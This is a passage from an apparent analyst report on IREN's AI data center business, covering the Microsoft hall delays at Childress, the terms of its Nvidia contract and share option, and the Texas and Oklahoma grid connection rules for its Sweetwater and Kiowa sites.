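The most certain cost is delayed revenue. Three halls at the average rate bring in about $121 million a month, so a delay from the end of December to the end of February would put off roughly $240 million. IREN expected the project to keep about 85% of its revenue after running costs, so the delayed earnings before interest, tax and depreciation would be about $205 million, far more than the price of the cables.

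IREN would recover the delayed revenue at the end of the contract if each hall's term starts when Microsoft accepts it. The published dates leave some doubt about this. A five-year term starting in February 2027 would end in February 2032, but TechInformed put the end of the contract in 2031, and the GPU loan is due by the end of that year. If the contract's end date is fixed, a late hall would earn slightly less in total.

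Cash from Microsoft may come later too, because its prepayment for each hall, about $485 million, is due before that hall's delivery date. IREN has already taken delivery of most of the GPUs. A hall's worth of equipment costs $1.45 billion, and it ages without earning anything until the hall is in service. IREN expected Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, to start arriving at the end of 2026, so the last GB300s at Childress may enter service after their successors are on sale. Microsoft's price is already fixed, which protects IREN from this for as long as the contract lasts.

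IREN warns in its results release that late delivery could reduce or delay customers' payments, leave IREN liable for service credits or damages, and give customers a right to terminate. IREN says the network change involved in the current delay will not lead to any penalty. That is plausible if Microsoft asked for the change, but delays with other causes might still lead to penalties.

The terms of the $3.6 billion loan show that Microsoft can refuse or terminate one hall without giving up the others. The borrower is a subsidiary, and the lenders' security is the GPUs and Microsoft's payments. If Microsoft doesn't accept a batch of GPUs, or terminates it, the subsidiary can sell them or rent them to someone else. IREN, the parent company, has to cover any loan payments the subsidiary still can't make. When its subsidiaries defaulted in 2022, IREN could instead leave their lenders with the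 mining machines.

IREN could probably find another tenant at present, as it reported that new contracts were fetching about twice what Microsoft pays per megawatt, or more. These higher prices make a termination less dangerous for IREN. They also give Microsoft a reason to keep the halls, since it would have trouble renting the same capacity elsewhere at its current price. Both would change if GPU rents fell sharply.

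The delay has also made it harder for IREN to raise money by selling shares. The share price fell 17% on 5 November, before the results came out, and rose 20% the next day. It then dropped about 10% on 10 November as analysts lowered their price targets, according to Moadel's *IREN Sinks 10% as Analyst Target Cuts Pile Up After Microsoft Delay* (2026). Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment bank, cut its target from $99 to $47 and wrote that the results had "missed on timing expectations". Some of the fall had other causes, since shares in other neoclouds fell too and Texas had just elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who wants to halt data center construction in the state.

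### What a grid connection can speed up

In early November, the racks in Horizon 2 and all three data rooms in Horizon 3 had power, but the halls still needed cabling, testing, the last GPU deliveries and Microsoft's approval. These remaining steps, rather than a shortage of power, delayed the halls.

Roberts said that Horizon 1 took about 14 months from the first earthworks to a certified GPU cluster, and cited an average of 18 months from JLL, a property services firm, for building a 50 MW data center without installing any GPUs. IREN had the advantage of a campus it already owned and had connected to the grid, which probably helped it start quickly. Even at 14 months per hall, the schedule it promised Microsoft was tight. A hall begun when IREN signed the contract in November 2025 would be ready in January 2027. Some work on the later halls may have started earlier, but the plan to finish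 all four in 2026 left little time for a change of design.

In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a plan to rent a data center in Britain from Nscale after the project's grid connection ran late, 信報財經新聞 reported. At Childress it asked for improvements and, by IREN's account, agreed to wait. The two-month delay is short compared with the time it takes to get a large new grid connection. Roberts told investors that anyone who started looking for one now would be waiting into the 2030s. IREN has an interest in saying so, since it sells access to power, but Microsoft's willingness to wait suggests that it had no quicker alternative.

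Comparing the four Horizon halls with the old mine at Childress shows how much work is left once a site has power. IREN added more than 540 MW of mining there in about a year. The halls need roughly 300 MW from the same grid connection and will have taken about 20 months if the last one is ready in February 2027.

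## The May 2026 agreement with Nvidia

On 7 May 2026, IREN and Nvidia announced a GPU contract, a right for Nvidia to buy IREN shares, and a partnership covering up to 5 GW of data centers. Under the contract, Nvidia is renting capacity in the existing buildings at Childress, where Microsoft is taking the new halls. Only this contract obliges Nvidia to pay IREN a stated sum.

| Part | Nvidia's side | IREN's side |
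|---|---|---|
| GPU contract | Pay about $3.4bn over five years | Buy, install and run the GPUs, from early 2027 |
| Share right | May buy up to 30 million shares at $70 each within five years | Issue the shares if Nvidia asks and the conditions are met |
| 5 GW partnership | An intention to support IREN's building program | An intention to build in line with Nvidia's design |

### GPUs in the old halls

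Nvidia will rent air-cooled Blackwell GPUs, a generation that includes the B200 and B300, in 60 MW of existing data centers at Childress. The contract is worth an average of $0.7 billion a year, a little over a fifth of the ARR IREN had under contract in May. IREN expected the GPUs, once running, to raise ARR from $3.7 billion, its target at the time for the end of 2026, to $4.4 billion.

On 19 May, IREN agreed to buy the equipment from Dell for about $1.6 billion, which covers GPUs, servers, storage, networking, integration and warranties. A subsidiary must pay for each batch within 30 days of shipping, so IREN pays for the GPUs before they generate revenue. The parent company guarantees the payments.

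Neither IREN's May results nor its filing on the Dell purchase mentions a prepayment by Nvidia. Microsoft is prepaying 20% of its contract, and by August other recent customers had prepaid 45% to 55% of the cost of their GPUs, according to The Energy Mag. On a $1.6 billion purchase, 45% to 55% would be $720 million to $880 million. Without a prepayment, IREN has to borrow more or use its own cash, and in May it was arranging a loan.

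IREN has not said how many GPUs Nvidia is renting, but its plans for similar air-cooled halls in British Columbia give a range:

- About 23,000 GPUs on 50 MW at Prince George is 2.2 kilowatts each. At that density, 60 MW would hold about 27,600.
- The 40,000 GPUs planned for 110 MW at Mackenzie and Canal Flats would draw 2.75 kilowatts each. At that density, 60 MW would hold about 21,800.
- Nvidia's $680 million a year would then come to between $2.80 and $3.55 per GPU-hour.

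Microsoft pays about $2.91 for a newer, liquid-cooled system. Nvidia's contract looks better for IREN relative to the price of the equipment, because its revenue would cover the Dell bill in about 2.4 years, before running costs and interest, compared with three years for Microsoft's contract. IREN also has to pay to refit the old halls, but that should cost much less than building new ones.

The schedule could slip. IREN aimed to begin commissioning in early 2027, when it now also expects to finish the delayed Microsoft halls. Dell is supplying both projects, and they may need some of the same technicians. If the GPUs take about six months to reach full operation, as those at Prince George probably did, much of the first-year revenue from Nvidia will fall in the second half of 2027.

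### Mirantis and the software layer

IREN calls the deal with Nvidia a "managed services" contract, meaning it runs software on the GPUs as well as keeping them powered and cooled. A customer with thousands of GPUs needs a way to divide them among its teams, start jobs, move work off broken servers and keep one team's data away from another's. Many companies do this with Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns programs to machines across a cluster. Running it at this scale takes skilled engineers, and AI work adds demands of its own, such as training jobs that may need hundreds of servers to start together.

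IREN lacked this experience when SemiAnalysis reviewed its cloud in 2025. On the day of the Nvidia announcement, IREN also said it was acquiring Mirantis, an American company that sells software and support for running Kubernetes across many clusters. One reason IREN gave for the acquisition was to support the Nvidia contract.

IREN's purchase of Mirantis was still pending in May and needed regulatory approval. The contract doesn't strictly depend on the purchase, because IREN could hire Mirantis as an outside supplier if the purchase took longer than planned. Owning Mirantis would give IREN a team it could also use for smaller customers, who are less likely than Microsoft to bring their own software. IREN warns investors that it has limited experience selling software and may fail to integrate the companies it buys. Nvidia will be a demanding early test, because it writes much of the software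 that other clouds run on its GPUs.

### A right to buy shares

The agreement gives Nvidia the right, but not the obligation, to buy IREN shares. Nvidia would pay $2.1 billion if it bought every share the right covers. IREN's shareholders have often read, incorrectly, that Nvidia has already invested this money or promised to. *Could IREN Become the Next Nvidia-Backed AI Winner?* (Jadeja, 2026) described "a direct NVIDIA investment commitment", and Autobound (2026), a service for sales teams, listed the deal as "fresh capital" that IREN might now spend with suppliers.

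IREN's wording made the mistake easier to make. A footnote in its May results begins "The investment will be made pursuant to a Securities Purchase Agreement", and only later adds that the $2.1 billion assumes full exercise of the option. Quartz (2026) correctly described the deal as an option.

The right works like a stock option, except that IREN would issue new shares. If Nvidia exercises it, Nvidia pays IREN $70 a share. If Nvidia does not exercise the right before it expires in 2031, IREN receives none of the $2.1 billion.

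Nvidia has a financial reason to exercise only when the shares trade above $70, since it could otherwise buy them for less on the market. They traded at about $18 in early November 2026. The table also uses two analysts' price targets from late August, $46 from J.P. Morgan and $90 from H.C. Wainwright, which TIKR's *IREN Shifts Primary Revenue Stream to AI Cloud Services* reported.

| Share price | Market value of 30 million shares | Nvidia's gain or loss if it paid $2.1bn |
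|---|---|---|
| $18 | $0.54bn | −$1.56bn |
| $46 | $1.38bn | −$0.72bn |
| $70 | $2.10bn | 0 |
| $90 | $2.70bn | +$0.60bn |

IREN's share price would have to rise by about 35% a year for four and a half years to go from $18 to $70. The right still has some value because the share price swings widely and Nvidia can wait. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, gives a value of roughly $5 to $8 a share, or $150 million to $240 million in all. This assumes an interest rate of 4% and annual volatility of 70% to 90%.

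Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company if Nvidia exercised its right to buy shares. IREN had 283.5 million shares outstanding at the end of October 2025, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025). Another 30 million would have given Nvidia 9.6% of the enlarged total. IREN has issued more shares since then, so the stake would now be smaller.

The public summaries of the agreement give few conditions. Nvidia (2026) described the right as "subject to certain conditions including regulatory". IREN adds in a footnote that the terms allow for adjustments, which in similar agreements usually cover events such as share splits. A purchase of this size might also require a filing with the US antitrust authorities, who review many large share purchases in advance.

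Some accounts say Nvidia can buy shares only as IREN builds capacity. BTW Media, for instance, wrote that the structure "ties capital deployment to execution". Under such a condition, Nvidia could buy more shares each time IREN installed a certain number of megawatts. Neither company's announcement mentions this, although the phrase "certain conditions" could cover it. The $70 exercise price has a similar effect, since the shares are unlikely to reach it unless IREN delivers a good part of what it has promised.

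It is also unclear what Nvidia gave in return for the right. The joint announcement presented it as part of the 5 GW partnership, but Davis Polk's *IREN $2.1 billion private placement*, a notice by the law firm that advised IREN, links it to the GPU contract at Childress. If the notice is correct, the right resembles a discount to a large customer, paid in potential shares, rather than an investment in IREN. It would transfer value from IREN's shareholders to Nvidia, worth 4% to 7% of the $3.4 billion contract at the November share price.

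### DSX and the 5 GW intention

In the joint announcement, the companies wrote that they "intend to support" up to 5 GW of "DSX-aligned" infrastructure across IREN's sites "over time". They set no minimum, date or budget. Nvidia did not promise to rent the capacity, finance it or reserve GPUs for it. IREN shortened this to a "5GW Strategic Partnership" in the headline of its results the same day. The figure covers IREN's whole pipeline, which in May included Spanish sites it had not finished buying and Australian projects that still had no connection agreement.

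The other two parts of the deal would cover little of the 5 GW. The GPU contract uses 60 MW, or 1.2% of it. Its equipment costs about $27 million per megawatt, and at that price, equipping the full 5 GW would cost about $133 billion. Nvidia's $2.1 billion, if it arrived, would pay to equip less than 80 MW.

DSX is Nvidia's reference design for large AI data centers, a set of specifications that builders can adapt. It covers the racks and their network, the power equipment, the liquid cooling, and the software that controls them. Engineers can test a layout in a detailed computer model before construction starts. One component, DSX Flex, lets a site use less power when the grid is short of supply, which could make a utility more willing to connect it.

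IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia strategic partnership with IREN targets 5G Watts AI infrastructure buildout* reports that Nvidia contributes the designs, while IREN obtains the power, develops the sites and runs the cloud. The companies expect the Sweetwater campus in Texas to be the flagship.

The announcement does not define "aligned" or require IREN to buy only Nvidia's chips. But a hall built to this design suits Nvidia's racks best, because the builder chooses the floor strength, cooling pipe size and power layout to fit them. Another company's chips could go into the same hall, but probably only after changes. The need for those changes would weaken IREN's position when it negotiates prices with Nvidia.

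IREN would also have to keep up with changes in Nvidia's design. In 2025, Nvidia showed plans for a rack drawing 600 kilowatts, three times the maximum IREN planned for in the Horizon halls. If the 5 GW takes a decade to build, the last halls may be very different from the first.

IREN could save time in return. Manufacturers can make cooling and power units for a standard design in advance, and engineers have fewer problems to solve at each site. A customer who already knows the design may also ask for fewer changes. This matters because IREN blames a customer's request for much of its delay at Childress. The GPUs for Nvidia's own use will provide little evidence of these savings, because they are air-cooled and go into buildings that IREN put up for Bitcoin miners.

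### When a supplier is also a customer

Nvidia designs the GPUs that IREN buys, will rent some of them back, and may become a shareholder. Critics of such arrangements argue that the supplier's money goes to a customer and comes back as orders, which investors mistake for independent demand. Around 2000, telecom equipment makers, including Lucent and Nortel, lent money to young network companies to buy equipment. When many of these customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the future sales.

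Nvidia invested $2 billion in the neocloud Nebius in March 2026 and bought shares in another, CoreWeave, to help it add more than 5 GW of computing by 2030, according to coverage collected by Autobound. BTW Media sees the IREN deal as a cheaper way to gain the same influence, because Nvidia gets a possible stake without paying up front.

The charge that Nvidia funds its own customer is weak in IREN's case. The share right has not paid for any GPUs, and at $18 a share it won't. The credit also runs in the opposite direction from the telecom loans, because IREN has to pay Dell within 30 days of shipping and then recovers its cost from Nvidia's rent over several years. If IREN failed in the meantime, Nvidia would lose a place to run its computers but would have no loan to IREN to write off.

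Nvidia does rent back its own products, however. It can count the sale of the GPUs as revenue soon after they ship, while the rent becomes an expense over five years, so its results look better at first. But over the full term Nvidia pays out far more than it takes in, because the rent totals $3.4 billion and the whole purchase from Dell is $1.6 billion, only part of which reaches Nvidia. The purchase is also less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026, which was above $200 billion. One contract of this size can't sustain Nvidia's sales, though many of them together might matter.

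Defenders of the contract answer that Nvidia needs the GPUs for its own research. Nvidia trains language models and develops AI for robots, cars and chip design, which all take a lot of computing. The known terms fit this explanation. Davis Polk describes the service as "dedicated" to Nvidia, and the contract runs for a fixed five years. If Nvidia had only wanted to support IREN, it could have promised to take whatever capacity IREN failed to sell, and paid nothing while other customers used it all. Neither company has said whether Nvidia may rent the GPUs to others. The research explanation would be weaker if it may.

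The price is another test of whether Nvidia is subsidizing IREN, since a subsidy would probably mean paying above the market. Nvidia's rent comes to $11.3 million a year per megawatt. If the 60 MW is a gross figure, as IREN's other capacity figures in the same release appear to be, that is about $17 million per megawatt of IT load. Microsoft agreed to $9.7 million in November 2025, and by August 2026 IREN was negotiating new contracts at about $25 million, according to The Energy Mag. Nvidia's price and signing date both fall between those two, so Nvidia may be paying more than Microsoft only because market prices rose.

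Even at a fair price, a contract with Nvidia is weak evidence that anyone else wants IREN's GPUs. IREN's other customers are better evidence. In August, IREN reported a multi-year contract with an unnamed frontier AI lab and recent signings with companies including Cohere, Perplexity and Figure AI. Nvidia has invested in all three named companies, so some of the money they spend at IREN may have come from Nvidia too. Microsoft, which accounted for about 60% of IREN's contracted ARR in May, can pay IREN from its own profits.

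## Sweetwater, Texas, and Kiowa, Oklahoma: 3.6 GW on two grids

More than 70% of IREN's 5 GW pipeline is at two sites where it has yet to finish a data center. It plans 2 GW at Sweetwater in West Texas and 1.6 GW at Kiowa in Oklahoma. Sweetwater is on the ERCOT grid, like Childress, but Childress had its connection before Texas rewrote its rules for large users. Sweetwater has had to go through the new process during an election campaign in which data centers were a major issue. Kiowa is on a neighboring grid, and much less information about it is public.

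### What IREN has at Sweetwater

The campus has two parts. Sweetwater 1 covers 1,700 acres and should eventually have 1,400 MW, while Sweetwater 2 covers 500 acres and should have 600 MW, according to w.media's *IREN granted conditional Base Load status for 2 GW Texas campus* (2026). IREN energized the substation at Sweetwater 1 in spring 2026 and expects to energize the one at Sweetwater 2 in late 2027.

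The data centers are further behind. IREN is building 300 MW (gross) at Sweetwater 1 and aims to deliver it in the last quarter of 2027, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN’s 2GW Sweetwater Hub Gets Conditional ERCOT Base Load Status*. That is 15% of the campus, or about 200 MW (IT) at IREN's usual ratio of IT to gross power, as much as the four Microsoft halls at Childress.

IREN probably needs these first halls to meet its 2027 target of 0.8 GW (IT), or 1.2 GW gross. British Columbia has 160 MW and Childress 750 MW, so 300 MW at Sweetwater would bring the total to 1,210 MW. IREN therefore seems to assume that GPUs will use all the power at the older sites and that Sweetwater's first halls will be ready on time. Because those halls are due in the fourth quarter, a delay like the one at Childress could push 300 MW, a quarter of the target, into 2028.

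### What an energized substation allows

A substation takes power from high-voltage transmission lines and lowers the voltage for the site. Energizing it shows that the connection works and ends what can be a years-long wait for large transformers. But building a substation for 1,400 MW does not entitle IREN to draw that much power.

That permission depends on the grid connection agreement and on a timetable that ERCOT calls a load commissioning plan. In its planning guide, ERCOT (2026) requires each plan to list and date the steps by which a site will raise its peak demand. Some steps may have to wait for new transmission lines, perhaps far from the site. IREN does not appear to have published the plan for Sweetwater, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 1,400 MW it will be allowed to use in 2027.

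The steps exist because engineers plan for equipment to fail. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, feed an area that already uses 700 MW. Together they have 1,300 MW to spare, but if one fails, the other has to carry everything, so a new data center can safely add only 300 MW. Even with a much bigger substation, it would have to wait for a third line to draw more.

ERCOT also worries about a large site disconnecting suddenly, which leaves power plants producing more than the grid can use. Its rules for newer connections forbid any layout in which a single fault, or the loss of two circuits on the same towers, would cut off more than 1,000 MW. If that rule applies to Sweetwater 1, IREN will have to split the 1,400 MW between connections that don't fail together. The rule seems to cover applications from before June 2025 only if the developer changes them.

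The grid connection doesn't guarantee power at every hour. ERCOT requires large sites to have breakers that the transmission operator can open remotely, so that it can disconnect a data center without shutting down the lines around it. Microsoft or another AI customer would expect IREN to have batteries and generators to supply power during a disconnection. For now, Sweetwater 1 needs little power because it has no finished halls.

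### Senate Bill 6 and the end of one-by-one studies

The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) regulates ERCOT. Until 2026, a developer who wanted a large connection applied to the local transmission company, which studied each project separately. The company's engineers added the new demand to a computer model of the grid, simulated failures, and looked for overloaded lines and unstable voltages. They then listed the upgrades the project would need, and ERCOT reviewed the results.

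This works if requests are rare. If two developers want the same spare capacity, the study result for one depends on whether the other goes ahead. The engineers may have to repeat the first study when they learn about the second project, then repeat both when a third arrives or one drops out. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), the record of the rule change, attributes a growing backlog to repeated restudies and poor coordination between transmission companies.

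By June 2026, ERCOT had received requests for more than 438 GW, and by 3 August the total was above 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, according to TheEnergyMag's *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). ERCOT's slides for NARUC, the association of US utility regulators, show that it expected to have about 105 GW of generating capacity that summer. Developers had asked for more than four times what the region's power plants and batteries could supply. Many of these projects will never be built, because a developer may apply in several places and build in only one, and until recently it risked little by applying.

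Texas tried to deal with this in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law covers new users of 75 MW or more. It requires the PUC to write standards that make these users pay for studies, show that they control their land, post financial security and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. In an emergency, ERCOT can order some large users to switch to their own generators or cut their consumption. Large users that connect after 2025, probably including both parts of Sweetwater, can also be cut off when a shortage forces ERCOT to order blackouts.

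The PUC was still proposing its detailed standards in the spring of 2026, after the law had passed, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT batch studies* (2026). Without waiting for the final standards, ERCOT copied the PUC staff's February draft into its own rule for a first joint study, Batch Zero, and planned to update the rule later. The PUC approved Batch Zero on 18 June 2026. IREN had taken part in the drafting, and in March it proposed new sections on how to divide the available capacity among projects.

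### What Batch Zero decides

ERCOT studies all the qualifying projects in one model and works out how many megawatts the grid can reliably deliver to each of them in each year from 2028 to 2032. The rules set this schedule:

- By 10 July 2026, developers had to meet the entry requirements. Local network companies had until 24 July to send ERCOT the evidence.
- By 7 August, ERCOT was to tell the network companies how it had classified each project. It missed this date.
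- By 9 April 2027, ERCOT has to report the results.
- Developers then have 30 days to sign a connection agreement for the power ERCOT has offered them.
- About three months later, probably in August 2027, ERCOT has to present a plan for the new transmission lines.

ERCOT puts each request into one of three groups. "Base Load" projects are far enough along that ERCOT includes their demand in its model from the start and does not reassess it. "Studied Load" projects compete for the remaining grid capacity. All other projects have to wait for a later study and can't switch on in the meantime.

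A developer gains a lot by avoiding the Studied Load category, because its rules can delay a project's power. ERCOT does not let an allocation fall from one year to the next, so it lowers the earlier year's figure if necessary. It also allocates nothing to a large project for any year in which less than 100 MW is available. Suppose the grid could serve a 600 MW project with 150 MW in 2028, 90 MW in 2029 and 400 MW in 2030. ERCOT would cut the 2028 figure to 90 MW, which would put both years below the minimum, so the project would get nothing until 2030 even though the grid could have served it with 150 MW in 2028.

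### What Base Load means for Sweetwater

On 8 September 2026, IREN announced that ERCOT had conditionally classified both parts of Sweetwater, all 2 GW, as Base Load. Base load usually means the demand that remains at all hours, but ERCOT uses the term for a project's position in the study. A companion rule also uses the term for the operating rights of projects that have qualified, as the law firm Willkie (2026) points out.

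The classification means that other developers in Batch Zero have to fit their projects around Sweetwater's demand, and IREN does not have to bid against them for capacity. Several other Bitcoin miners turning to AI did less well, according to TheEnergyMag's figures.

| Developer | Conditional Base Load | Conditional Studied Load |
|---|---|---|
| IREN | 2,000 MW | Not disclosed |
| Galaxy | 1,630 MW | About 2,600 MW |
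| CleanSpark | 585 MW | 300 MW |
| Ionic Digital | 466 MW | Not disclosed |

Galaxy applied for Base Load status for a 700 MW project, but ERCOT moved the project to Studied Load. IREN has other projects in Batch Zero but has not disclosed their size, location or category. It plans to add them to its announced pipeline when it signs their connection agreements.

But Base Load status doesn't mean that 2 GW will be available when IREN wants it. ERCOT models a project's demand separately for each year, and the two parts of Sweetwater may have qualified in different ways.

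Sweetwater 1 probably qualified as Base Load, which includes any large load switched on between March 2022 and 10 July 2026. This assumes that ERCOT counts the substation's energization in the spring as switching on the load. For each year, ERCOT protects only the lower of two demand forecasts for the site: the one in its load commissioning plan and the one used in ERCOT's regional planning.

Sweetwater 2 had no energized substation in July, so it must have qualified by another route. One route accepts projects that had passed an early test of grid stability by May. Another requires completed grid studies and proof that the developer has ordered equipment with long lead times, controls the land and has a customer committed for at least five years. A company that will use the power itself doesn't need the customer contract, which suits IREN because it operates the GPUs it rents out. A third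 route requires local permits and signed construction contracts instead. IREN has not said which route it used.

How a project qualifies can affect when it gets power. Some projects qualify because planners have already approved new transmission lines to serve them. Until all those lines are due to be in service, ERCOT may count such a project's Base Load as zero and make it compete for an allocation. If the project depends on a line that is missing from ERCOT's construction list, ERCOT can assume that the line won't be ready until 2034. A developer could therefore truthfully announce 600 MW of Base Load and still have no firm power in its first years. Public information doesn't show whether this applies to Sweetwater 2.

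The word "conditional" adds more uncertainty because IREN has not said which conditions apply to Sweetwater. TheEnergyMag reports that, under ERCOT's notice of 3 September, a project may still have to pass verification, correct technical data in its model, or get an exception because it missed an entry requirement. Verification is routine for an honest developer, but a request for an exception could fail. ERCOT can ask developers for evidence until 9 April 2027, and it removes any project whose sworn statements turn out to be materially false.

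IREN warns in its annual filing that changes to ERCOT's procedures could delay energization or alter how much power its Texas sites may use. The announcement on 8 September probably made a change to Sweetwater's power limit less likely, but didn't rule it out.

### The audit and the permit pause

Batch Zero had been in force for less than a month when Abbott intervened. He had welcomed data centers for years. In 2015 he signed a law giving large ones a 20-year sales tax exemption, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". But rural residents had begun to object to the centers' use of water and power, and in 2026 he was running for reelection.

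In a June letter, Abbott wrote that households should not have to pay for grid equipment built for data centers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The Tribune also reported that the tax exemption would cost the state $3.2 billion over two years. On 30 June he called for an end to the exemption and a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods. On 3 August he ordered ERCOT and the PUC to audit every data center waiting for a connection. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that developers had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on nearby communities or risk losing access to the grid.

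Abbott also paused approvals to power up large new data centers. The pause could have delayed about 300 of them but did not cover many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). ERCOT postponed the Batch Zero classifications past the end of August because it needed more time to check the data. It planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

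On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), to stop issuing permits to data centers until they had completed the audits. Developers need TCEQ permits for air pollution from backup generators and for stormwater on building sites. Abbott lost the election on 3 November. Ten days later, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

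The notice ended the permit pause without clearing or rejecting any particular project, and Sweetwater's status was still conditional when IREN last described it. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that some people who follow Texas policy doubted from the start that the audit would slow the industry, partly because Abbott had given few details.

The pause probably did IREN little harm at Sweetwater. The company had energized its first substation before August, and the first halls aren't due until late 2027. A pause of the same length in autumn 2027 would be more serious, because that is when IREN hopes to energize Sweetwater 2 and deliver those halls.

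### What the next governor could do

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, campaigned on an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the Legislature passed protections for Texans (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). She told a television station that it would cover "any new permits". Her conditions for lifting it go beyond Abbott's audit. Companies would have to prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, use licensed union labor, and give up their subsidies and the non-disclosure agreements they sign with local officials.

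*Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), from Gina Hinojosa's campaign, argued in July that a governor could impose such a halt alone, by emergency executive order. Hinojosa also said a governor could call lawmakers into a special session, according to Courier Texas. The power to call a special session is well established, but the power to impose a halt by order is less certain, because Texas governors have limited direct authority over state agencies and a developer could ask a court whether data centers amount to an emergency.

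Hinojosa may not need such an order, since the TCEQ stopped issuing permits on Abbott's instructions. The governor appoints the commissioners of both the TCEQ and the PUC, but their terms are staggered and the Senate must confirm them. Hinojosa will therefore begin with Abbott's appointees, who may be slower to follow her instructions.

A lasting change needs a law, as critics of Abbott's pause said in KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). Texas lawmakers begin their regular session on 12 January 2027 and can sit for 140 days, until the end of May. Hinojosa takes office a week after the session starts, and approvals could stay paused under her until lawmakers act (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026). ERCOT's Batch Zero results are due midway through the session, so lawmakers could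 change the terms just before developers have to sign.

A halt on new permits would harm the 300 MW under construction less than the other 1.7 GW, because the 300 MW should already have most of its permits. The end of the tax exemption could affect both. IREN is paying Dell $5.8 billion for the equipment in the Microsoft halls, which are about the same size as Sweetwater's first phase. If IREN would otherwise qualify for the exemption, losing it would add about $360 million to the price of a similar purchase, at the state's 6.25% sales tax rate.

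Hinojosa has reason to keep her promise because many voters oppose data centers near them. In an August poll of 1,200 registered Texas voters that Bickerton cites, 57% opposed building a data center in their community and 30% supported it. But investment on this scale brings jobs and local taxes, and a quarter of the AI data center construction planned in the United States is in Texas.

### Who pays for the grid

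At full power, Sweetwater would use as much electricity as 500,000 homes do at peak hours, by ERCOT's rule of thumb that a megawatt serves about 250. Critics of such sites say other customers may have to pay for the lines that serve them. Raman (2026) makes this case against IREN in *Texas Greenlights 2GW Data Center Without Naming the Grid's Cost*, published by PowerSov, a campaigning website. Network companies build for the demand that developers promise and recover the cost from all their customers, even if the demand doesn't come. Raman points out that Sweetwater 1 has a 1,400 MW substation but only 300 MW of data centers under construction, and that the public can't see IREN's minimum payments, its collateral or what it would owe if it left.

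Some of this is wrong or overstated. Raman suggests that Sweetwater has no signed connection agreement, but the IREN statement quoted as evidence was about the company's other, unannounced projects. The article also warns that customers will pay for new gas plants. In most of ERCOT, private companies build power plants at their own risk, so customers don't pay directly for unneeded ones, although heavy demand from data centers can raise the market price of electricity. Developers must also pay for the equipment that connects their sites to the grid.

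The argument about transmission lines is stronger. ERCOT spreads the cost of the high-voltage network across the whole region, and the security that developers post against it can be small. Where no study gives a more exact cost, the Batch Zero rules set the security at $50,000 per megawatt, which would be $100 million for 2 GW. Raman wants $1.5 million per megawatt, or $3 billion for a site of that size, plus a contract of at least 15 years and payment for 85% of the reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it. The GPUs and other equipment for Nvidia's contract at Childress cost about $27 million per megawatt, so a developer that can finance them could probably afford the higher security, unlike a speculator with only land.

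IREN does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. Data center companies usually reply that a large new customer helps to pay for the existing network, which lowers everyone else's share. That is true if the customer arrives, stays, and doesn't need too many new lines. It would be true of Sweetwater at 2 GW, but much less so if IREN built only 300 MW.

How IREN uses the power also affects what it pays. Texas has traditionally divided transmission costs according to each customer's demand at the highest peak in each of the four summer months. Bitcoin miners could predict those peaks, switch off for an hour or so and avoid most of the charge. IREN warns in its annual filing that its AI customers' uptime requirements may limit how far it can cut consumption. An AI campus would therefore pay more toward the network than a mine of the same size, but it would also add more to demand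 when the grid is closest to its limit, increasing the need for new lines and power plants. Senate Bill 6 required the PUC to review this method of dividing costs by the end of 2026.

### Kiowa: what is known and what isn't

In February 2026, IREN announced the Kiowa site, which has 2,000 acres and a planned 1.6 GW of power. IREN expects the first power in 2028, but the full amount could come years later.

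Most of Oklahoma, including Kiowa, belongs to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States. A data center there asks a local utility for service, and the utility asks SPP to study whether the transmission network can carry the load. In 2025, SPP's board approved a faster process for what it calls high-impact large loads, a category that starts well below the size of the Kiowa site. The process is meant to produce an answer in about 90 days when a developer or utility adds new power plants along with the demand. SPP has also worked on a conditional service that would let a large user start before the new lines are ready if it accepts interruptions, which would have suited a Bitcoin mine better than an AI customer.

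The utility matters more at Kiowa than at Sweetwater, because in Oklahoma the utility usually sells the electricity as well as delivering it. IREN does not appear to have named the Kiowa utility, and the site's location isn't enough to identify it, because state law lets some new users above 1 MW outside towns choose among suppliers.

It is also unclear what IREN has signed. The company counts Kiowa as secured power and says it adds projects to its pipeline after signing their grid connection agreements, but its pipeline in May included Australian projects without such agreements. Even a signed connection agreement wouldn't show whether a utility has promised to supply 1.6 GW of electricity, or at what price.

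Several other facts that would help to judge the site don't seem to be public:

- how many megawatts IREN can use in each year from 2028
- which lines and power plants someone has to build first, and who pays for them
- how much security IREN has posted, and what it owes if it doesn't use the power
- whether SPP has finished its studies
- when IREN will start building, and for which customer

Little local reaction is on record either. That could change once IREN applies for permits or its utility asks to raise rates. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures related to data centers, and in the vast majority they backed some kind of restriction or ban, according to Bickerton.

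### Two ways to supply a gigawatt

The two grids differ most in who has to ensure there are enough power plants. ERCOT leaves this largely to the market. If demand grows faster than supply, prices rise and investors should respond by building more plants. Nobody has to find 2 GW of new generation before Sweetwater connects, so the connection depends mainly on whether the lines can carry the power.

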